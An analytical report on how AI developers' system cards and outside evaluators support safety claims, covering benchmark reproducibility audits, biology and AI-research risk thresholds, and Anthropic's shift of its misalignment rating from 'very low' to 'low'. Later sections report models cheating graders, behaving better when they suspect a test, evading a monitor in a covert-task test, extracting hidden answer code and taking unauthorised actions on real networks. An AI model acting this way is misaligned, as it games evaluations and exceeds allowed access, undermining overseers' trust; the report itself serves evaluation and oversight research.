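*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these audits, counts benchmark scores rather than sentences. It covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks from 30 organisations, grouped into 50,461 entries, each for one model on one benchmark under one scoring rule. Of these entries, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings for rerunning the test.

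The basic settings for an ordinary benchmark are temperature (which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) and the maximum length of an answer. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of entries and the length limit from 95.6%. For tests of agents, the basic settings also include the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no entry had either. Even a complete entry might not be enough to repeat a result exactly, because the basic settings don't include the hardware or the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

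Some of the gap may come from how the researchers built the database. They drew on leaderboards, evaluation software and contributions from other researchers, so they could easily have missed a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card. *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, defines a blank as "not reported". A more cautious reading is that the database received the score without the setting.

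The same caution applies to a second finding, that the median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled. The researchers took much of their information from an automated collection, which had a match for 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Most benchmarks therefore started with many blank fields, whatever their creators had published.

To compare developers with outsiders, Reuel, Chim and colleagues looked at 180 cases in the database in which both had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. Comparing all the reports from each group could mislead, because the groups cover different models and benchmarks, and outsiders might prefer tests with good documentation. On average, the outsiders' entries had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in, and the developers' had 0.0%.

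The model and benchmark are the same within each pair, so neither can explain that difference. A likely reason is that outside evaluators often use standard software that records the settings automatically, while developers publish a table of scores. If so, developers could close much of the gap with little effort by releasing the settings file along with the table. Outside evaluators also did poorly, leaving out about five in six settings. The 180 pairs are a tiny and possibly unusual part of the database.

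Only about 900 of 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark (1.8%) had results from more than one party. Of 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 (51.9%) had scores that diverged by more than 5%.

These results do not show that half of all single-source scores are wrong. Only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairings with several parties showed a divergence above 5%, probably because in most of them the parties had not reported matching metrics. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance, so on a test with 30 questions, two changed answers are enough to exceed it, moving the score by 6.7 points. Organisations also choose which results to repeat, and they may concentrate on scores that already look doubtful.

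Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the results on public safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks. But developers mostly base their risk determinations on other tests, which tend to be private, so the lower figure offers limited reassurance about the most important claims in a system card.

### Disclosure by company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of claims. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), checked whether 13 companies disclosed each of 100 items, from the sources of their training data to their policies on whistleblowers. Each item is worth one point. Scores averaged 40.69 and ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026, but there appears to be no later edition of the Index.

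A few of the 100 items bear directly on whether outsiders can check a developer's tests:

| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the safeguard tests | 0 |
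| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI were the four companies that reported risk tests at release. Only IBM made its tests reproducible. The missing information about overlap between training data and test questions affects even the capability scores, because a model that was trained on the questions can do well without having the ability being tested.

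The average fell from 58 in 2024, but much of the fall may be because the items were harder to satisfy. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the rest, often to make them stricter. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its overall score was still among the highest.

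A company's score also depends on how much it cooperates. The average rose by almost ten points after companies received provisional scores and clarified or added to their disclosures. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research centre behind the Index, only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Anthropic did not agree, so the researchers compiled its report.

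*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating a bare statement from a test result. It scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on seven topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. A report got 0 on a topic it did not cover, 1 for a vague mention ("We check for X"), 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64.

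Part of that gap comes from how the researchers selected the reports. They found outside studies by searching for each topic, so nearly every study contained some information on its topic, while a developer's report got a zero for each of the seven topics it skipped. The comparison is therefore sound evidence that developers leave out many of these topics, but weaker evidence that they report badly on the ones they cover.

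### Why there is no meaningful average

The table shows why these results can't be combined into a single figure for how many safety claims hold up.

| Study | Material | Unit | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | 16 documents, 12 developers | claim | a reader can validate it from what the developer released | 21% |
| Mahule | 68 Hugging Face cards, 24 HELM reports | claim | good support on a three-point scale | 38.1% |
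| Moshood and colleagues | 2 system cards, 3 topics | claim | prompts can produce relevant evidence | 51.8% |
| Reuel, Chim and colleagues | results for 5,816 models | score | no basic setting is missing | 3.5% |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | item of disclosure | the company discloses the item | 40.69 out of 100 |
| Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues | developers' reports on 7 topics | report on one topic | detail, from 0 to 3 | average of 0.77 |

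Pooling the claims from Chaudhury and Mahule gives 36%, close to Mahule's result because 412 of the 473 claims come from Mahule. Adding the 50,461 benchmark entries lowers the pooled figure to 4%. The unweighted average of the three sources' percentages is 21%. These figures are calculated correctly but don't describe any real set of documents.

The audits differ in what they check as well as in sample size, so they can reach different verdicts on the same claim and all be right. Suppose a system card for an invented model, Heron, says that it refused 94% of the requests in a public benchmark, and names the benchmark but not the temperature. That claim is measured, and Moshood and colleagues would call it testable. Reuel, Chim and colleagues would flag the missing setting, and Chaudhury might well fail the claim because the procedure is incomplete.

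Researchers also differ in what they count as one claim. Chaudhury and Mahule took an average of about four claims per document. Moshood and colleagues found 28 per card in just three areas, and they cite work by Khuu and colleagues that identified 74 claims in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. A researcher who splits sentences into more claims, or takes every claim instead of a selection, will get a different mix of strong and weak ones.

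The studies do agree that developers publish results much more readily than the means to repeat them. This pattern appears in the claims Chaudhury examined, the benchmark database and the company scores, so one method is unlikely to have produced it.

### How often declarations read as measurements

None of these studies, and apparently no other published study of system cards, measures how often developers word a declaration as though it were a measurement. The share of claims worded as findings that have no test or attestation of their own (the mismatch rate) is therefore unknown.

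Chaudhury's figure can't replace it, because the 79% of claims that were not directly verifiable may include many real test results whose prompts the developer kept private. They may also include sentences such as "we judge the risk to be low", which an outsider can't verify but which are clearly judgments rather than measurements.

Some related work comes closer to such an audit. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* is a close reading of how developers turn test evidence into public safety claims, using eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *RIGOURATE* (2026) describes a way to measure exaggeration in scientific papers, based on 10,641 claims from abstracts and introductions and the evidence for them. *Silent Revision* (2026) is about undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks.

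*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), which covers research into the inner workings of AI models, is the nearest precedent in design. It used seven AI models to code 186 claims, rating separately how strong a causal claim the wording made and how strong a claim the method could support. The models' agreement was 0.66 for the method and 0.56 for the wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If people have similar difficulty with system cards, they will find it harder to classify how strongly a claim is worded than to classify the evidence behind it.

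To choose its claims, a study of the mismatch rate would first need a complete list of recent cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards* is a possible starting point. It covers 28 models from nine developers between April 2025 and September 2026, although some models share a card. Reading all the cards is feasible but slow. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) collected 22 cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take one person about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

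The researchers would split the text into single claims and draw a random sample from every card, with separate samples from the summary and the body because wording often changes between the two. They would also need to decide whether to count every card equally, which would describe the average card, or every claim equally, which would let the longest cards dominate the result. Anthropic's cards are the longest on average in the collection by Campsie and colleagues.

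The main figure should cover prose, with a separate count for tables. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports on six model cards from one publisher that contain the same kind of claim, based on the same evidence. The claim appears in prose in three cards, as a bare pair of scores in two, and in a single table cell in one, so a sample of prose alone would miss half of these. But including tables in the mismatch rate would add hundreds of cells. Nearly all of them are measured, so they would push the rate towards zero without making any sentence in the card less misleading.

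Two people would first independently classify the wording of each claim. They would see only the sentence, without the developer's name or the surrounding text, because someone who knows that no test exists may read the sentence as an opinion. Two other people would then search the full card and label what the claim rests on. They can't avoid learning who the developer is, but they can work without seeing the wording labels.

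Searching is the slow part, and AI tools could help. When Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on a similar task, it found information that the human team had missed for an average of 13 of the 100 items per company. For an average of eight, it missed information that the team had found. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so a person would still have to check each passage. A person should also make the final judgment when the model comes from the developer whose card is being checked.

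The percentage of matching labels isn't enough to measure agreement, because coders agree fairly often by chance. Suppose each of two coders calls 40% of the claims mismatches, and they agree on 85% of the claims. By chance alone they would agree on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. The corrected figure is (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. Krippendorff's alpha, a common agreement statistic, works similarly and also handles more than two coders. A
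 usual rule of thumb is to draw firm conclusions at 0.8 or above and only tentative ones between 0.67 and 0.8.

The Transparency Index suggests that the evidence labels could reach at least the lower of these bands. Its scorers agreed 89.4% of the time, or roughly 0.75 after a similar correction. If the wording labels fall short, having more people read each sentence would help. Whether a sentence reads as a finding depends on what readers expect, so twenty ordinary readers might judge this better than two experts.

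**Sample size.** The basic formula for a 95% interval of plus or minus five points is 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ 0.05², where p is the true rate. The required sample is largest when p is 50%, at 385 claims worded as findings. At the proportion in the September cards (11 of 16), the researchers would have to draw about 560 claims to get that many findings. The same precision for each developer would require 385 findings per developer.

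That is enough to describe a fixed list of cards, provided the researchers sample from all of them. A conclusion about system cards in general, including ones that developers haven't written yet, needs more cards. If a tenth of the variation in labels is between cards rather than within them, the margin of error with 25 cards can't fall below about six percentage points, however many claims the researchers code. Coding 17 claims from each of 60 cards would reduce it to five points.

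A larger sample doesn't correct labelling errors. If the true rate were 20% and coders mislabelled one claim in ten in each category, they would report about 26%, which is outside the five-point margin. The researchers should therefore publish every sentence with its labels and the passage that supports them, so that readers who disagree can recount.

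## From test scores to conclusions about risk

A developer that judges a model safe on biological weapons does so in two steps. It scores the model's test answers, then draws a conclusion about risk from the score, usually together with other evidence. The audits of system cards and benchmarks mostly concern the first step. But a reader could rerun every test in a system card, get the same numbers, and still not know why the developer concluded from them that the risk is low. Biology is a good subject for following a claim through both steps because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used versions of the same virology test.

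### Reporting the score

STREAM, a checklist from 2025, covers what an outsider needs to know to interpret a chemical or biological benchmark result. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Example of what a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
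| Construction and grading | 9 | the number of questions |
| Elicitation | 3 | the safeguards active during the test |
| The model's performance | 3 | the uncertainty in the score |
| Baseline | 5 | how human experts did |
| Interpretation | 5 | a result that would overturn the conclusion |

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used this list to assess three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked reports that were already unusually detailed, so the results probably overstate how well the industry reports its evaluations. Some criteria are alternatives (one set applies if people grade the answers, another if a model does), which leaves 23 to score. For 16 of these, at least one developer met the criterion at least in part, and for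 eight, at least one met it in full. No developer met the other seven, which include printing a sample question, describing elicitation in full and naming a result that would have changed the conclusion.

Taking the best of three reports overstates how good each one was. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria on a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The reports also had different gaps. On the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no intervals.

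Google DeepMind's chart had no human scores, so it showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the difference on the other three was plausibly within the margin of error. The comparison slightly favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts had taken a harder version.

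These reports are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a STREAM scoring of the 2026 cards. Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 fills some of the gaps. It includes confidence intervals for the virology test and, for a test of RNA design, the number of attempts (eight), the time and computing budget, and a baseline of 57 people from the relevant job market. It still includes no sample question from any of the biology tests.

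### One virology test in two formats

The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measures how well a model troubleshoots problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question and reported 59% for o3, the same as its earlier model o1. On this evidence, o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later ran both models in the format it recommends, which requires the model to pick out every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

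Both pairs of numbers are correct. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, so a better model could not score higher. The harder format showed a nine-point gain, about a quarter of o1's score. It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for its choice of format, because it disclosed the format and SecureBio published the recommendation after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI didn't discuss how the format might affect the result, though it had done so for another test that it converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

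Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem in 2026. It updated its copy of the virology test to suit newer models, and two of its models swapped ranks. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 to Claude Opus 5's 0.59 on the old version, and 0.59 to 0.55 on the updated one. Anthropic reports both sets of scores and says it doesn't consider the differences meaningful. The results show that a score can move by three or four points for reasons that have little to do with virology.

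Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the updated test, more than two and a half times the human experts' average of 0.221, which Anthropic uses as its mark for notable ability. These figures alone don't show how likely the model is to help someone cause a catastrophe.

### Strong scores and reassuring verdicts

Zach Stein-Perlman argued in a 2025 post on his blog ailabwatch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, that developers usually didn't explain how their test scores supported their conclusions about risk. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which put o3 just below the threshold. It reported four biology tests. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put o3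 below the threshold.

He had similar complaints about the other two. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks, but published only six multiple-choice results. A reader couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold but didn't make clear which of its many tests the judgement depended on. In cybersecurity, OpenAI ruled out danger because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises. One of its systems solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what percentage would have been sufficient.

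Stein-Perlman also complained that developers underestimated their models because they elicited capabilities poorly. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, while METR had already got 0.51 with the older Sonnet 3.6. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts can make this much difference because a model that solves a task one time in ten will usually fail a single try, but has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A user can often keep the attempt that worked.

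The complaint about missing explanations is well supported. Reed and colleagues, using a fixed checklist, also found no report that stated a concrete condition that would have falsified its conclusion. The evidence on elicitation is less systematic. Stein-Perlman calls his examples cherry-picked, and Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman also accepts that Google DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest safety, though the company hadn't stated its thresholds.

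The verdicts may still be correct. A model can do very well on multiple-choice virology and still be little use to a novice in a laboratory, so developers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down. A verdict can also be right when the reasoning behind it is wrong. When other researchers redid some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman concludes that Meta's reasoning was totally wrong, but that its model didn't have dangerous abilities.

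By 2026 much of this dispute had gone away, mainly because developers had dropped their reassuring conclusions instead of justifying them. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic treats its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning that they could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has passed this threshold, and it describes its choice as conservative. A developer that treats a model as having a dangerous capability no longer has to explain why strong test scores don't demonstrate that capability, but the same question comes up again at the next threshold.

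### Who decides, and what would change the decision

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, company leaders make the final decision. Google DeepMind's framework, as of September 2025, left it to a corporate governance body that the framework didn't name. All of these people work for the company that wants to release the model, which is a good reason to want to know beforehand what results would make them decide against releasing it.

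Developers commit only loosely to how test scores will determine their conclusions about risk. OpenAI sets cutoff scores for its automated tests, but a model that exceeds one only triggers a closer look. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It proposes instead that developers should have to make a strong argument for safety, and notes that companies may have very different ideas of what a good argument is.

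That flexibility lets a developer choose its decisive evidence after seeing the results and, even in good faith, give the most weight to whatever supports a release. But fixing the evidence in advance would also have caused problems in some cases. Anthropic, for example, plans to retire a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade gene synthesis companies' screening, because the test's automatic grader can pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens on this test, a result that might have counted as reassuring under a rule written two years ago.

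### The biology verdict in 2026

Anthropic's higher biology threshold, CB-2, covers new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2, and the September card gives enough detail to follow the reasoning.

The scores give this verdict little support. In the RNA test, people and models study a small set of measurements, predict how other sequences will behave and design better ones. Mythos 5.1 scored above the 90th percentile of the human participants on prediction, and one of its eight runs beat the best participant. It also passed Anthropic's threshold on a test of predicting which modified virus shells will assemble correctly. Anthropic calls each test an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient". The strong results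 on both tests therefore leave the CB-2 question open, though a poor result would have been a fairly good reason to rule CB-2 out.

A planning exercise gave more direct evidence, some of it worrying. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The company that ran the exercise concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agrees. But five teams is a very small sample, and the specialists weren't necessarily among the world's leading ones.

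Anthropic weighs this against the opinions of experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Reviewers reported that the model rarely had new ideas, made overoptimistic plans until challenged, and made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more. Anthropic treats weak ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreported literature and poor technical calibration as disqualifying for CB-2.

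This argument is reasonable, and much better than a bare statement that the model was "below the thresholds of concern", but it has two problems. First, the experts generally used an earlier version of the model without its safety training. Anthropic suspects that this version showed the weaknesses more strongly than the released one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence. Second, it isn't clear how much the model would have to improve to change the verdict. The closest thing to a stated condition is a rating of 4 from an expert, but three chemists gave ratings from 0 to about 3, so a lot would depend on which expert Anthropic asked.

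For known weapons, Anthropic instead concedes the ability and argues that the risk is low because of its safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. The virology score then matters little, and the reader needs to know whether the classifiers were on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that the filters had been off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. It also weakened a verdict from February. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review on his blog thezvi, gives the change as "very low" to "low". If the filter gap was the reason, the mistake was in what the company had declared about its own practice, and a more careful virology test would not have caught it.

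### Staff experience as evidence

Anthropic's policy is more specific about AI research than about biology. A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is a likely cause. A dramatic acceleration means a doubled rate of progress, which doubling every researcher's output wouldn't necessarily achieve. Progress compounds, so if better algorithms and more computing power normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate would fit two such years into one and give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

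Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 meets neither condition, relying most on its staff's daily use of the model. Staff found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored key instructions. These problems are believable, but Anthropic quotes no specific examples, and it doesn't say how many people contributed or how it collected their views.

There is a good case for giving this evidence a lot of weight, because staff see the model on long, messy projects that are hard to turn into a benchmark, and they notice failures that nobody thought to test for. But people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Technical staff surveyed by Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview reported an average productivity gain of about fourfold, which METR suspects was too high. Anthropic itself put the effect on overall progress at less than a doubling.

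Anthropic had also relied on its staff in its February *Risk Report* (2026), which based its determination about AI research mainly on a survey of 16 people. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

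Anthropic has since added a test, CoBench, that at least has a stated threshold. The model is given the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more. A score below 85% is therefore evidence that a model couldn't replace them, but a higher score wouldn't prove that it could. In the August report, according to Mowshowitz, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and an unreleased internal model 62.8%, which is still about 22 points short. The 85% threshold is itself a judgement, but it is useful because it could later be shown to be wrong.

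The September results also show that Anthropic gave its staff's impressions more weight than the test score when the two disagreed. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on CoBench than Opus 5, but staff had the impression that it was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that the score may be an artefact of the test, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations. That may well be right, and both models were presumably far from 85% anyway.

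For acceleration, Anthropic uses an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, against 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. All three are above the trend line from before Mythos Preview, by about the same margin, so Anthropic reads Mythos Preview as a one-off jump and not the start of faster growth. It's hard to be confident of this so soon. Mowshowitz estimates that 1.5 points is about a month of progress. Over the nearly five months from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1, normal progress would then add about 7 points and doubled progress about 14. The 95% interval around the Mythos 5.1 score alone is almost 11 points wide. (Models in the same index share some of that error, so the comparison between them is probably tighter than this suggests.)

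Anthropic's other measures of acceleration are mostly redacted. It reports that they show no sustained doubling attributable to AI, but that they lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent change. The lag is a more serious weakness because Anthropic regards such a doubling as an early warning of much faster growth. In August it rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before, citing the saturation of its most concrete tests and early signs of possible acceleration.

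Staff experience is the evidence that counts most, but it is also among the least documented. Readers know much more about how CoBench works than about how the developer used staff experience to reach its determination.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's misalignment rating covers the risk that a model takes harmful actions of its own, such as sabotaging safety research or poisoning its successors' training data, that make a later catastrophe substantially more likely. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first rating in the series below. Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and added a warning for Mythos Preview in April.

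| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | deployed as of summer 2025 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | all models as of 15 July | low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 added | low |

In the August report, Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims, which Mowshowitz goes through one by one. It divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of a model's behaviour, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. For each part, the risk is a product:

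risk = probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

As Mowshowitz points out, this is true by definition. Anthropic describes the factors with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so nobody can multiply them. The formula does show that the argument is fragile, because one small factor is enough to make the product small, but the factors depend on each other. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to act without a monitor noticing), and the company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

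The September card has new evidence on that first claim. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts when it didn't reason first and 13.9% when it did. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% either way, against the weaker monitor then in use. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining its current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight it faced. That is defensible because one figure is higher and the other lower, but a reader most concerned with the worst case would see the 22% as weakening the claim.

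But Anthropic gave a different reason for changing the rating in August: its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had disclosed three such incidents on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without cyber safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability, and that an outside company's test environment gave them internet access by mistake. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

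These were tests of hacking ability that produced evidence about alignment by accident. Mowshowitz writes that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic learned of the three break-ins only through a large retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. If the underlying rate were three in 141,006, or about one in 47,000, a test with 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of catching at least one break-in. Most alignment tests would miss behaviour this rare unless they were designed to provoke it.

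It is tempting to say that the revision proves the earlier "very low" was wrong. It doesn't quite do that. Anthropic attached no probability to either phrase, and it wrote that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating, even as it raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty. What the incidents damaged was confidence that the company would notice when its models did something seriously wrong. The "very low" ratings seem to have depended on that confidence more than their wording suggested. (The damage is only partial, because monitoring of Anthropic's own internal use is separate from an outside company's test environment.)

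There had also been warnings. In April, Anthropic reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think they posed significant risks at its models' level of ability at the time, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It kept its risk rating at "very low", which was an honest judgement, and disclosed these doubts with it. Four months later, it had more capable models and another process failure, and this one affected outsiders.

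Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could not have justified calling the overall risk "very low" in August, because its eighth claim rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. One possible answer is that "very low" could have applied only to the remaining risk, since Anthropic uses the eighth claim to justify leaving engineered misalignment out of the analysis. But then the phrase would have described only part of the risk, and few readers would have realised it.

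Anthropic deserves some credit for raising the rating when its own arguments pointed the other way. It could do so because it had presented the rating as a judgement, and a judgement can reflect an embarrassing surprise that doesn't show up in any of the scores.

### What testing can't settle

Developers can fairly reply to much of this criticism that better reporting of scores won't settle whether a model is dangerous. Tests saturate, as the virology format did for o3 and as many of Anthropic's AI research tests have since. Harder tests take time to build and may soon saturate too. But saturation doesn't justify reassurance, because a developer that has been using low scores to rule out an ability loses that argument when a model passes the test. Anthropic acknowledged this for Claude Sonnet 3.7, saying it no longer considered a biology benchmark valid for ruling out danger. Stein-Perlman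 noticed that it didn't repeat this for Claude 4 and just reported that its models were below the threshold.

Models can also recognise tests. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing", and one of its experiments, described by Mowshowitz, shows how this can distort a score. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward, and it learned to cheat on tasks to please the grader. When they told it that one coding test was checking for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour in such a test. The same warning made no significant difference to the model from before this training. A developer that used only the version of the test with this warning would have underestimated how often the trained model cheats.

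The cybersecurity incidents show the opposite error. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found in a later assessment that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. When a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its score is too reassuring, but a model that behaves badly because it mistakes the real world for a test can do real damage. Testing is still useful despite both problems. A high score on a virology or hacking test is good evidence that a model has the skill, because an ability is harder to fake than to hide, while a clean record on a behaviour test is weaker evidence that it will behave well outside the test.

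Declared claims are likely to become more important as models improve, because the easier tests stop ruling anything out, the behaviour tests become harder to trust, and more of the argument depends on what experts and staff think. That is probably unavoidable, but developers can still choose how they present the judgement. For CB-2, Anthropic names the weaknesses that decided its judgement and the reasons it isn't more confident. For AI research, it names staff experience as the main factor but leaves out most of what a reader would need to assess that experience. For misalignment, it explains why it changed the rating but still doesn't define the scale. Mowshowitz read the same August report and was inclined to call the risk "medium". Without a definition of "low" or "medium", it's hard to tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the risk or only about the word.

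## What outside evaluators vouch for

Readers who don't want to rely on a developer's judgement of its own model can look for an outside evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention outside testers in their September 2026 cards, but such mentions can reflect any of four grades of attestation, which differ in what the outsider vouches for. Some outsiders test a model and publish their own report. Others test it and leave the developer to summarise what they found. Others review the developer's reasoning and do little new testing. Sometimes a developer mentions outside evaluators without giving any of their findings.

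Most of the cases below involve METR, because it works with several developers and publishes the terms of that work.

### Testing a model and publishing the result

METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire.

METR usually measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task (in hours of skilled human work) at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol's time horizon was hard to estimate because METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate is about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours (interval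 13 to 11,400) if METR excludes the attempts with cheating.

METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

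OpenAI's system card claims that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the High threshold. METR vouches for less than that. It evaluated only one of the models, Sol, and ruled out only that it reaches the threshold above High. If Sol were well into the High range, OpenAI's claim would be false even though METR's conclusion was correct.

The attestation is also less independent than it looks. METR's own test was inconclusive, so it did not show that Sol was below the threshold, and part of the remaining evidence came from OpenAI. The attestation is still useful because METR has seen many models and had no obligation to agree.

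### One sentence in a card and the text behind it

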